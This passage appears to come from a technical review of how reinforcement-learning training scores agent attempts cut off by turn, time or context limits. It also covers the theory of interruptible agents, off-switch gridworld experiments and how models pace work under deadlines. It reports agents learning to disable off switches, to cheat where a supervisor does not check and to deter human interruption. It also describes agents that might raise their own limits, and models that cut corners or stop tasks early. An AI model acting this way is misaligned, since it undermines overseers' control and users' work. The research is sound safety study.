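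Song and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model that had first learned from about 60,000 recorded attempts by stronger models. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of its attempts hit a limit, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests. When they graded the abandoned code, they found that 24.3% of these attempts already contained a correct fix. They say the agent kept working because it lacked confidence or because it had written tests too strict for its correct fix to pass.

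When Song and colleagues masked the cut-off attempts, as Together AI had done, the reward fell steadily until training collapsed. When they instead forced the agent to submit and gave half the reward, it rose steadily. They suggest that their result differs from Together AI's because of the starting model and the tasks. Together AI began reinforcement learning without first training on recorded examples and used a single, easier set of tasks, while Song and colleagues' model had already learned to work at length on harder and more varied tasks. They did not test either factor, which would have required running both treatments on both models or both sets of tasks.

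Placed side by side, the experiments conflict less than their conclusions do, because no two of them compared the same pair of treatments.

| Project | Did better | Did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Partial masking | Zero scoring, which collapsed |
| Zeng and colleagues | Partial masking | Training on cut-off attempts as negative examples |
| Together AI | Masking | Apparently forced submission at full value, which collapsed or did so sooner |
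| Song and colleagues | Forced submission at half value | Masking, which collapsed |

The four rows are consistent with an ordering in which forced submission with a discounted reward works best, masking comes second, and zero scoring and full reward for unsubmitted work both do worse. If that ordering is right, the discount matters a great deal, because it is the only difference between the best treatment and full reward, one of the worst. But no project has run all four treatments on the same model and tasks, so differences between the projects could explain the pattern equally well.

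The weights may also help explain the collapse that Song and colleagues saw. Their reward started at about 0.35, which implies that roughly 41% of finished attempts succeeded. The push towards finishing would then have been about 0.29 with forced submission, but only 0.08 with partial masking and zero with full exclusion. So weak a push would have done little to get an agent out of loops of needless checking. But it can't fully explain the collapse, because the web research agents of Zeng and colleagues trained stably with a push that was probably not much larger than 0.1.

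Despite the stronger push, the attempts of Song and colleagues' agent grew longer during training. When tested with a limit of 150 turns, it most often used between 120 and 140. It seems to have learned to use most of its budget and still submit in time, rather than simply to work faster. The half reward may have helped, since it left long attempts worth something.

### Comparisons outside software repair

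*Budget Internalization* (2026) compared penalties, masking and forced answers in models that were not agents but were trained to reason within a fixed budget of tokens. Such training tends to improve answers within the budget but leaves the model less able to benefit from a larger one. Penalising cut-off answers made this loss worse, and masking them did not prevent it. Forcing an answer from the unfinished text nearly removed the loss at large budgets, but it also gave up the gain at the training budget.

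The effect doesn't require a penalty. In the same study, supervised training on reasoning that had been artificially cut short raised accuracy by 9.3 points with 8,000 tokens and lowered it by 38.4 points with 64,000. Training on answers that ended naturally changed accuracy by −1.4 and +4.3 points, respectively. A model can therefore adapt to a limit through training on examples shaped by that limit. Masking could have the same effect, because it leaves only the attempts that fit within the limit.

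*AdaTurn* (2026) concerns agents that search an image for details over several turns. At the turn limit, the agent has to give its best answer, and training rewards that answer if it is correct. This forced answer contributed most of the improvement over an earlier agent, Mini-o3, when both had only four turns. Training on the whole attempt worked better than training on the last answer alone, which suggests the agent learned to prepare for the limit during earlier turns.

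The image agent gets a final turn, unlike a repair agent under forced submission, so its training includes examples of what to do when time is up. This makes its cutoff somewhat more like a request to wrap up, although the agent still earns its reward by completing the task.

### When masking removes too much

Masking discards data, and the amount rises quickly as cutoffs become more common. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a run in which a recommended masking setting stopped a model from learning. Many of the model's answers were long for good reason and regularly reached the length limit. The setting discarded most of each batch, leaving too few attempts in each group to compare. The reward went flat, and the cause was not visible in the loss.

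A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the software runs eight attempts at each task and fully excludes those that hit a limit, and that half of the finished ones succeed. If limits stop 20% of attempts, about 97% of groups still contain both a success and a failure to compare. If limits stop 80%, only about 31% do. (This assumes that the attempts are independent and that all tasks are equally hard; real tasks vary, which would lower both figures.)

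Verma raised the length limit so that the good long answers could finish. He recommends masking where cutoffs are abnormal and warns against it where they are a common result of ordinary reasoning. This is one practitioner's diagnosis, with no figures for the share of attempts lost and no controlled comparison of the two limits. But it is consistent with the arithmetic, and it may also help explain the collapse that Song and colleagues saw. They ran only four attempts per task, so masking one attempt removed a quarter of the group.

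Masking can also discard useful penalties. Several projects penalize particular mistakes within an attempt, such as a tool call that the harness can't read. In the training of Liufu and colleagues, the software replaces the usual advantage with −5 on such a message, or on one with malformed reasoning. In the example of eight attempts, an ordinary failure would get about −0.8 if the advantage is divided by the spread of rewards, as it is in their training, so the special penalty is roughly six times as strong. It also applies only to the faulty message, not to the sensible steps around it.

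When Liufu and colleagues removed these penalties in one experiment, success in training fell from 76.6% to 2.3% within three updates. They ran the experiment only on a variant of their method where a first try and its follow-up share the final reward, so a rejected fix earns a reward if the second try succeeds. The penalties may matter less when each try keeps its own reward, but nobody tested that.

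In this experiment, which did not concern cutoffs, a small change in how the update treats bad messages ruined a run almost at once. That affects how far the other comparisons can be trusted. If malformed calls also use up an agent's turns, masking every attempt that hits the limit would remove the examples that teach the model to stop making them. None of the comparisons above reports how often malformed calls used up the turns.

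Zeng and colleagues' software masks attempts that run out of turns, but it trains on attempts with an unreadable tool call, which it ends immediately and usually gives a score of −0.2. Earlier, they had returned the error to the agent and let it continue. This worked for an 8-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter one often collapsed into producing malformed calls after about 40 updates. The cutoff they added deliberately penalizes something the agent did, whereas a turn limit also stops agents that are working well.

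### Crashes and other failures outside the agent

Most of these projects treat a crash more leniently than an exhausted budget. When a container fails to start, Song and colleagues exclude the attempt from both the rewards and the update. *Maco-RL* does the same with infrastructure failures. It also excludes them from the baseline, because counting them as zeros would lower the average and make the other attempts in the group look better than they were.

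*iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a coding model for industrial uses such as chip design. Compiler crashes, simulation timeouts and failed graphics processors originally all produced rewards of 0. Training therefore treated equipment failures as the model's mistakes, and the developers could not tell a faulty service from a task that was too hard. The revised system retries attempts affected by a fixed list of recognised system failures and masks those it still can't judge. Any failure not on the list counts against the agent's code, so bad code can't escape its penalty by causing an unusual error.

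Scoring crashed attempts as 0 would do limited harm if crashes were random. If a fraction f of attempts crashed regardless of what the agent did, the average reward would be (1 − f)pq. The update would be weaker and noisier, but it would point in the same direction. However, crashes aren't entirely random, because attempts that run longer or use more tools have more chances to crash. Scoring crashes as 0 therefore works like an additional limit on length and tool use.

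Excluding the crashed attempts does not fully solve this. *K2-Horizon* reports that infrastructure failures were associated with long or tool-heavy attempts, so the surviving attempts were a biased sample of the group. Its training system therefore discards all the attempts at a task if any of them fails this way. KAT-Coder's developers found sandbox failures in 16% of attempts before their repairs and 2% after, though not all of those failures ended the attempt. If attempts crashed at those rates, this rule would discard about 75% and 15% of groups of eight, respectively. Discarding whole groups may also replace the original bias with one against tasks that need long attempts, since those tasks will lose their groups most often.

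Some cutoffs come from the training schedule. In *Maco-RL*, the system discards unfinished attempts each time it sends a new version of the model to the machines that run the agents. These attempts aren't penalised, and by the algebra above they don't directly push the model to finish. But a long attempt is more likely than a short one to be in progress when the new version is sent, so the model learns from a smaller share of its long attempts than of its short ones.

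## When a learner adapts to interruptions and when it ignores them

Scoring a cut-off attempt 0 treats the unfinished work as worthless, even if the agent would have submitted a working fix two turns later. Before developers began training language models as agents, reinforcement learning researchers had studied when this is right, as well as the related problem of people interrupting an agent. Their results come from small simulated worlds and mostly from other learning algorithms, so applying them to coding agents requires some inference.

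### Time limits that belong to the task, and those that do not

Much of this theory concerns agents that learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect from a given state. After each step, the training software moves the estimate for the old state towards a target, usually the reward for that step plus the estimated value of the new state. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because it uses one estimate to improve another. When a time limit stops the agent, bootstrapping still needs a value for the state the agent stopped in, so designers must decide what value to use.

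Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the right value depends on the purpose of the limit. If the task itself lasts a fixed time, nothing after the limit counts, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. If developers use the limit only to vary the agent's experience by restarting it often, the task would have continued, so the software should add the estimated value of the state the agent had reached. In the table, r is the reward for the latest step, s′ is the state that followed, v is the estimated value, and γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

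| What happened after the step | Target if the limit belongs to the task | Target if the limit is a convenience of training |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself ended | r | r |
| The time limit ended the episode | r | r + γv(s′) |
| The episode continued | r + γv(s′, time left) | r + γv(s′) |

Suppose a repair agent runs out of turns with a fix that would have a 70% chance of passing if the agent could continue. It has earned no reward so far, so the target is 0 in the middle column and about 0.7 in the right-hand column.

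Pardo and colleagues compared the two targets on a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. The agent lost 1 point for each move and nothing for standing still, and an episode lasted at most three steps from a random starting cell. An agent that knew the time left learned to walk to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and to stand still otherwise. An agent trained with the right-hand targets learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere, which is the best plan without a time limit. It could learn this from three-step episodes because each cell's estimated value is calculated from the estimate for the next cell on the path. A cell next to the large goal is worth 49, and a cell one step further away is worth −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5.

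A standard agent, which had no clock and treated every timeout as a real ending, learned neither plan. It always walked towards the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to reach it.

The choice of target also affects what the agent does once the limit is gone. Pardo and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. An agent whose input included the time remaining learned to throw the robot forward just before the end, and the robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit could hop for at least a million steps after training on episodes of only 200.

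An agent that knows how much time is left can judge when a risk is worth taking. In another of their tests, a car behind a slow queue earns a reward only if it reaches an exit before time runs out. Waiting in the queue moves it forward 50% of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. If the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for trying to overtake straight away, assuming the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts leave the car where it was. The agent with a clock learned to adjust its risks to the time left, while an agent without one can only learn a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position.

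If the limit never changes, an agent can work out the time left from the time already spent. A language model reads the whole conversation at every turn, so it could in principle learn a fixed turn limit even if the harness never includes it in the conversation. It can't track a time limit this way if the limit also counts delays on other machines.

Standard software now makes this distinction. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe *Gymnasium*, a library that reports the end of an episode as either termination or truncation. Termination means the agent reached a state that ends the task, such as success or failure, so no further reward is possible. Truncation means time ran out although the task could have continued. In their example of a racing car, if the last lap ends in termination, the car may cross the line at a speed that would make it crash moments later. If the lap ends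 in truncation, training favours slower driving that the car could keep up.

By these definitions, a submitted patch is a termination and a turn limit is a truncation. A full context window is harder to classify. The agent fills it by reading and writing, and then, as with a termination, can take no further step unless the harness can shorten the conversation. But the size of the window, like a turn limit, has nothing to do with whether the bug is fixed.

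Zero scoring treats all of these endings as terminations, which suits an agent that will work under the same limits after training. For an agent that gets more turns later, like that of Tang and colleagues, the limit is there mostly to make training easier, and under the theory unfinished work should get some credit.

### Interruptions that override the agent

A time limit applies wherever the agent is, but people usually interrupt an agent because of where it is or what it is doing, so the agent can learn which situations lead to interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for a trip outside to about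 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

To fix this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in the warehouse. When someone presses the button, a separate interruption policy chooses the robot's actions. The robot should then learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They call a learner safely interruptible if, for any interruption policy and any rule about when to interrupt, the behaviour it learns under interruption becomes, in the long run, as good as the best behaviour for the uninterrupted task.

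Two classic algorithms give opposite results. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the reward to expect after taking action a in state s. They differ only in the target for each update:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action that the agent actually took next)

If a person forces the next action, the forced action enters Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Sarsa therefore learns lower values for states where people interrupt, and can learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also show that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The changed version computes the target with an action sampled from the agent's own policy, even if a different action is carried out.

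A two-state example in their proof shows how an agent can learn to avoid interruptions. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8, or move to the second state and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2. But in the second state, a person can force it to take an action that earns nothing. If this happens at least half of the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that learns the value of its interrupted behaviour will then stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

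The guarantee for Q-learning requires a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Constant interruptions would prevent this exploration, so at first the agent must sometimes carry on after someone presses the button. In one schedule that works, the chance that it responds is 1 − c/log(t), where t counts the steps so far and c is a constant, so the chance approaches 1 very slowly. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable world, but they leave open whether methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a table of values, can be made safe so easily. Current training of language-model agents mostly uses such methods.

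"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves open how to handle interruptions announced in advance, such as a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m. The agent should then prepare for the interruption and not resist it, which the paper suggests may need a completely different solution. A turn limit with a countdown is closer to this case than to a stop button pressed without warning.

### Why deleting interrupted episodes is not enough

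Leaving interrupted episodes out of training doesn't always stop interruptions from biasing what an agent learns. A short post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, gives an example. An agent chooses between option b, worth 1/2, and option a, worth 1/3 on average (ignoring the discount). Option a sometimes leads to a state where a person always interrupts, and the software deletes those episodes. The remaining episodes of option a average 2/3, so the agent learns to prefer option a, even though it is worth less and leads to more interruptions.

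Excluding all cut-off attempts can go wrong in the same way, as with the agent that finishes one attempt in twenty and still looks better than a reliable one. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows when deletion is harmless. In its model, the chance of an interruption at a given step may depend on the current state and action, but not on what that action leads to. The steps that remain after deletion then still accurately reflect how the environment responds to actions. A server error at a random moment roughly meets this condition, but a turn limit doesn't when the software deletes whole attempts, because the deleted attempts are exactly those that turned out to be long.

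### Actions that someone else can change

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem beyond stop buttons. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and rewards. It assumes that the world carries out whatever action the agent selects. Langlois and Everitt add one more component:

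P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π

They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. If P_A always gives the agent's own choice, this is an ordinary Markov decision process. Otherwise, P_A can represent a person who takes over, a filter that blocks dangerous commands, or a damaged motor. P_A can also depend on the agent's whole policy, so it covers a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it act.

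In the usual model, several ways of stating the agent's objective lead to the same behaviour, but they can lead to different behaviour once someone can modify the actions. Under direct reward maximisation, the objective is to have the highest average total reward, whatever the reason for that reward. By Proposition 1, a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal for the process with the modifications included. If modifications reduce reward and some behaviour avoids them, the optimal policy may use that behaviour. The agent can move to states where modification is less likely, for example by disabling an off switch, or change its own actions so that they don't trigger the supervisor.

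The Bellman optimality objective, on which Q-learning is based, requires a table Q that satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′))

and a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q. Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward. Proposition 2 states that a table and policy satisfy this exactly when they are optimal for the process without any modifications. The proof takes one line, because P_A doesn't appear in the equation. The highest Q in the next state belongs to the best action the agent could select there, even if a supervisor would never let it happen. An off switch therefore doesn't lower the value of the route that passes it, and a detour to disable the switch only adds steps.

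### The off-switch experiments

Leike and colleagues had already tested two neural-network agents on the grid with the off switch. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly with the help of a value function, learned to press the button that disables the switch, but Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not. The researchers attributed the difference to A2C being on-policy, which means it learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning is off-policy and can learn about one policy while following another.

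Langlois and Everitt dispute this explanation. They repeated the off-switch test with simpler algorithms, including two on-policy versions of Sarsa. "Empirical" Sarsa learns from the action that was carried out. "Virtual" Sarsa instead uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy, which is essentially the repair that Orseau and Armstrong proposed. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries many policies and keeps those that earn the most reward, so it comes closest to maximising reward directly.

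| Algorithm | Type | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | On-policy | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning although it is on-policy, so the on-policy/off-policy distinction can't determine whether a learner adapts to interruptions. Langlois and Everitt attribute the behaviour to the objective that each algorithm satisfies in the long run. Their argument corrects the earlier explanation but is consistent with the earlier observations, and Leike and colleagues had already noted that a simple modification can make some on-policy algorithms safe. The result for virtual Sarsa is slightly less clear than the table suggests, since individual runs sometimes switched between strategies late in training. Langlois and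 Everitt think that a fixed learning rate made those runs unstable.

The last column shows the downside of ignoring modifications. In that test, a flask of whisky on the way to the goal gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. The algorithms that leave the off switch alone drink the whisky, because they also ignore the damage to their own future actions. A coding agent that learned to ignore every cutoff would probably have a similar weakness and plan badly for real deadlines.

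In a third test, a supervisor checks what the agent does in a simulation before allowing it to do a real task. Cheating brings more reward than honest work in both the simulation and the real task, but an agent that cheats in the simulation has to abort the real task with a penalty. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa cheated everywhere and received the penalty. Empirical Sarsa avoided the real task and cheated in the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task, which brought the most reward. According to Langlois and Everitt, the agents with the lowest rewards are arguably preferable here, since their cheating is obvious to the supervisor.

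These results depend on which action the training software records. Rainbow ignored the off switch only because Leike and colleagues changed their code to record the action that the interruption forced instead of the one the agent proposed. If the code had recorded the proposed action, the data would have shown an agent that tried to move and failed, as if it had hit a wall. Q-learning would then have taken the interruption into account like any other fact about the world. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about the whisky, which Q-learning would avoid if the software treated the random actions as part of the world.

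A training cutoff also normally looks like part of the environment to the learner. It ends the episode with whatever reward the agent has, without replacing any of the agent's actions. Q-learning would therefore also learn to avoid cutoffs if the software treated them as terminations. This may explain why Pronovost and colleagues' simulated lunar lander learned to avoid emergency stops, each of which ended the episode.

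Even an agent that has no reason to avoid interruptions may cope badly with them. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones that carry a memory of what they have observed. After a supervisor took over and then returned control, the memory contained less usable information about the surroundings, and collisions became more likely. A design that gave the drone information about the interruption reduced these collisions by 74%. A coding agent similarly relies on its conversation as a running record, so accepting a stop and resuming safely afterwards may need to be trained separately.

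### Where language-model agents fit

No published proof covers the training of language-model agents, so what follows is an inference from these results. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is the best-known of the methods that compare several attempts at one task. It has no value function, so its baseline doesn't include an estimate of the value of a half-finished repair. It therefore can't use the right-hand column of the earlier table, and the developers have to assign an interrupted attempt a score or leave it out.

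The standard agent on the two-goal grid walked towards goals it couldn't reach because its value estimates spread from cell to cell. Pardo and colleagues point out that methods based on complete returns don't have this problem. GRPO uses complete returns and has no value function, so it avoids the problem, but it can still miss the best behaviour if the agent can't tell how much time is left.

Some methods for training language models use learned value functions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separately learned value function helps to calculate an advantage for each token. It adds that such training commonly uses a discount factor of 1. With that setting, an early success earns no more than a late one, so any pressure to finish quickly must come from something else, such as a limit.

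ByteDance's *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a value function to train on unfinished answers to mathematics problems. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens, the software updates it on what it has written so far, and the model continues the same answer in the next round, up to a total of 24,000. When the text breaks off, the method assumes that the next state has the same value as the current one. With no discount and no reward yet, the last token gets an advantage of 0, so the break counts neither for nor against the model. The method reached 62% on a mathematics competition, slightly above the best earlier method in its comparison, and made training up to 2.5 times as efficient. However, these were single long answers, and the value of a half-repaired program is probably harder to estimate.

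*SCoPE VLM* (2025), which trains a model to find its way through long documents, adapts GRPO to give unfinished attempts an estimated final reward. The estimates are usually lower than the rewards of completed attempts, and the developers welcome this because it gives the model a stronger incentive to finish.

The problem also depends on the reward coming only at the end. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model gives feedback on every token that the trained model writes. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) proves that cutting attempts short at random leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the limit doesn't affect what the model writes before it. The feedback already given remains valid, so a cutoff removes information without penalizing the model.

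Outcome rewards can approach this if one attempt contains several tasks. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives a model several problems to solve in sequence. In an example with three problems, no attempt finishes them all, but attempts with two, one and no correct answers get rewards of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the software can still compare them. If each attempt has only one answer, at the end, a limit that cuts off every attempt gives them all the same reward, and the model learns nothing. For a limit to teach an agent to finish, some attempts must therefore do better than the cut-off ones.

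GRPO is closer to direct reward maximisation than to Bellman optimality. It scores whole attempts and reinforces whatever preceded a high score, and no part of it represents the best action that would have been available without the cutoff. Under zero scoring, the plain policy gradient raises the average reward with all cutoffs included, which is the objective in Proposition 1. Masking and exclusion make GRPO less like direct reward maximisation because they remove some or all of the penalty for being cut off.

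An experiment in an appendix to Langlois and Everitt's paper seems to count against this classification. They tested REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from which GRPO descends, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. A modification made the actions that the agent preferred less likely to happen. The evolution strategy learned to prefer the worst action and averaged about 0.55. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning, so it did not maximise reward. It probably failed because it updates the policy as if the policy had chosen the actions that the modification produced. A turn limit doesn't cause this error, because the agent wrote everything in the record up to the cutoff. The error could matter if a supervisor replaced some of an agent's commands during training and the software treated the replacements as the agent's own.

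### The agent has to be able to influence the cutoff

An incentive to avoid cutoffs changes what a learner does only if some behaviour makes cutoffs less likely. Cutoffs that are equally likely whatever the learner does, such as random crashes, don't change which behaviour earns the most reward, so even a perfect reward maximiser would act as if they did not exist.

A turn limit is different because the chance of reaching it depends on how many turns the agent uses. If the harness enforces the limit from outside the sandbox, the agent can't change it and can make a cutoff less likely only by changing its pace or getting more done in each turn. Reasoning models can make this kind of adjustment. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that giving negative advantages to answers that ran past the length limit taught the model to use tokens more efficiently. Training first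 reduced the number of cut-off answers, and the finished answers became more accurate only after about 100 updates. Agents that work over many turns don't always adjust so well. For example, Geng and colleagues' unmasked run collapsed.

Avoiding the cutoff in the stronger sense, by moving or disabling the limit, requires a way to do so and also attempts in which the agent tries it. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent tries every action in every state without end, so it is certain to find the button. Training a language model offers no such certainty. Suppose that raising a limit would lift an agent's success rate from 40% to 50%. In a run of 100,000 attempts, an agent that does this once in 10,000 attempts would do it about 10 times. The advantages of those attempts would add up to about +1, with random variation of about 1.6 in either direction, so the update might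 well discourage the behaviour. An agent that does it once in 100 attempts would accumulate about +100, with a variation of only 16, and training would almost certainly reinforce it. (These figures ignore any change in the behaviour during the run.)

The model's prior knowledge therefore matters a great deal. A gridworld agent finds the button by moving at random. A language model has read many examples of programmers extending a timeout or editing a configuration file, so it may try these actions often enough for training to reinforce them, even though it explores only a tiny fraction of the possible commands.

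The agent may also be able to influence the person who interrupts it. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't dare to brake when the car behind is very close, so the rear car learns to follow dangerously close. Adam can still take control at any time, but the rear car's behaviour deters him from braking.

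Training with only technical cutoffs offers no such opportunity, because no person takes part in the attempts. The propositions describe what an agent learns in the process it trains on, so they don't predict how a language model trained this way will respond when a person tells it to stop.

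## Hurrying: how agents pace their work against a limit

An agent that can't extend its limit can still change how fast it works, so if cutoffs in training teach agents anything, it will most likely show in their pace. Working faster is often sensible. A person with four hours for a job should plan it differently from a person with eight, and should keep some time for a final check. Speed becomes harmful when an agent gives up a better result it had time to reach, or skips a check that would have caught a mistake. To distinguish sensible speed from harmful speed, a study must estimate how much the unused time or skipped check would have improved the result, and few studies do. Much of the evidence also comes from finished commercial models whose training is largely secret.

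### Six models under shrinking limits

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It is a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. There is no passing score, so the agent has to judge when to stop.

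Six models attempted every task at the full time limit and at seven shorter limits. The shortest was 1/128 of the full time, or less than four minutes for a typical task. The instructions always stated the limit. If a run reached the limit, the harness stopped the agent and graded the work as it stood, which amounts to forced submission without a discount.

| Model | Share of time used at 1/128, 1/16 and 1/2 of the full limit | Share of runs cut off at the same limits |
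|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 106%, 100%, 98% | 90%, 42%, 14% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106%, 100%, 98% | 75%, 22%, 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88%, 82%, 87% | 27%, 1%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60%, 67%, 75% | 1%, 0%, 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 103%, 88%, 80% | 62%, 19%, 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92%, 81%, 60% | 21%, 4%, 0% |

(Some figures exceed 100% because the harness checked the clock only between turns.)

OpenAI's Astra and Sol worked right up to almost every limit. Anthropic's two Claude models stopped on their own after a fairly constant share of the allowed time (82 to 88% for Fable and 60 to 75% for Opus), even though the longest limit was 128 times the shortest. Cole and colleagues infer that the Claude models plan around the limit rather than what the task needs. The DeepSeek model used a smaller share as the limit grew, as expected of an agent that mostly takes as long as the task seems to require.

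Getting cut off did not hurt Astra's score much. At the shortest limit, Astra averaged 8.1 points and Opus 2.3, even though the harness stopped 90% of Astra's runs and almost none of Opus's. This result depends on the grading rule. If cut-off runs had scored 0, and the remaining 10% of Astra's runs were typical, its average would have been about 0.8. Leaving a safety margin wastes time when the harness submits unfinished work at the limit, but it can be the better strategy when cut-off runs score 0.

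At half the full limit, the Claude models also submitted their work more often, with nine versions in a typical run against five for the OpenAI models. Only the last submission counted, so submitting often reduced how much work an agent could lose to a cutoff.

An agent that stops early can still be strong overall. Fable caught up with Astra at a quarter of the full time limit and led by 54.6 to 44.2 at the full limit, where it left about a seventh of its time unused.

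### What a longer deadline changes

A further experiment with Opus changed the time limit and the instructions stating it, but kept the same task and tools. On the aircraft task, Opus scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours than with four. No run reached its own limit, and 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours.

Most of the improvement must have come from the 38 shorter runs, which would also have fitted into four hours. Opus averaged roughly 27 points under the four-hour limit. If the shorter runs had done no better than that, the ten longer runs would have needed to average about 95 to produce the gain. Only one of 112 benchmark attempts on this task, by any model, reached 100.

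The clearest measured case of harmful haste comes from Opus, which could fly its aircraft in a private simulator 12 times before submitting. It always used all 12 flights, then typically submitted within 15 to 20 minutes, often with hours left. It used them faster when the limit was shorter. The last flight came after a median of 79 minutes with eight hours available and 51 minutes with four. With sixteen hours, Opus spaced its flights about four times as far apart, worked for an average of 8.9 hours instead of 2.5, and gained another 10.8 points. A typical run under the four-hour limit lasted 1.1 hours, so Opus had plenty of time for the slower approach that earned more.

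The effect was similar but smaller in storm-surge forecasting. Extending the limit from four hours to eight raised Opus's score by 7.1 points, and 40 of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four hours.

Other early stops look more like good planning. Cole and colleagues examined the records of 720 Opus runs on five tasks. On four of the tasks, Opus checked its deadline in its first or second step and stopped when too little time remained for another change and a full test. One run stopped for this reason with about 23 minutes left.

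Agents may lose little by stopping this way. On two of these tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's code in memory, new runs of Opus and Sol got one more hour to improve finished work. The average gain was half a point, and Opus made its code layouts about 5 points worse. These runs started without the earlier run's conversation, so the result may understate what the original agent would have gained by continuing. But Opus misjudged some stops. On a database task, it quit about an hour early because it expected little further gain, though it hadn't tested its program on larger, unfamiliar inputs.

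Not every model responds to a stated deadline. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 worked on the aircraft for 1.57 hours when it had eight hours and 1.61 hours when it had sixteen, and its scores were almost identical. Opus's response to a deadline therefore probably reflects something in its training.

### Context anxiety

The best-known report of an agent hurrying comes from Cognition, which described in September 2025 how it had rebuilt its software agent, Devin, for Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Fortune (2025), Cognition found that the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it approached the end of its context window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when plenty of space remained, because its estimates of the remaining tokens, though very precise, were consistently too low.

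Cognition called this "context anxiety", a name that describes behaviour and is not evidence of an emotion. When an agent leaves a task unfinished with room left in its context window, its haste is clearly harmful, but Cognition's report is a developer's observation and includes no figure for how often this happens.

The model's shortcuts seem to have depended on how much space it estimated it had left, since it was not generally careless. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that Devin's overall test scores rose by 12% with the new model, and praises how well the model tested its own code.

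Anthropic later confirmed the problem in a 2026 account of its work on long-running agents. Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early so often that compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, did not solve the problem. The engineers instead started a new agent with an empty context window and gave it notes on the work so far. The behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, a later model, so they could drop the restarts.

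The improvement shows that a capable agent can work within a finite context window without hurrying in this way. It is unclear what Anthropic changed, and no similar account of its newer models appears to have been published. Opus 5.5's early stops on OWE-Bench don't show that context anxiety has returned, because they involved a clock and a correctly stated limit.

In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, the commentator Kellogg (2025) guessed that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 inside Claude Code, its coding harness, which can compact a long conversation. A model trained this way might learn to write summaries as its context fills up. It would have learned this habit from a limit, but not necessarily from unrewarded cutoffs, since compaction allows the work to continue. Kellogg's only evidence is the similarity between the model's habits and the harness's features.

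### Fewer tests as training proceeds

Changes during training bear more directly on what cutoffs teach, but fewer projects report them. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* reports how often a software agent ran tests before submitting its fix. The agent trained on the same tasks twice, and the table compares the first ten updates of each pass.

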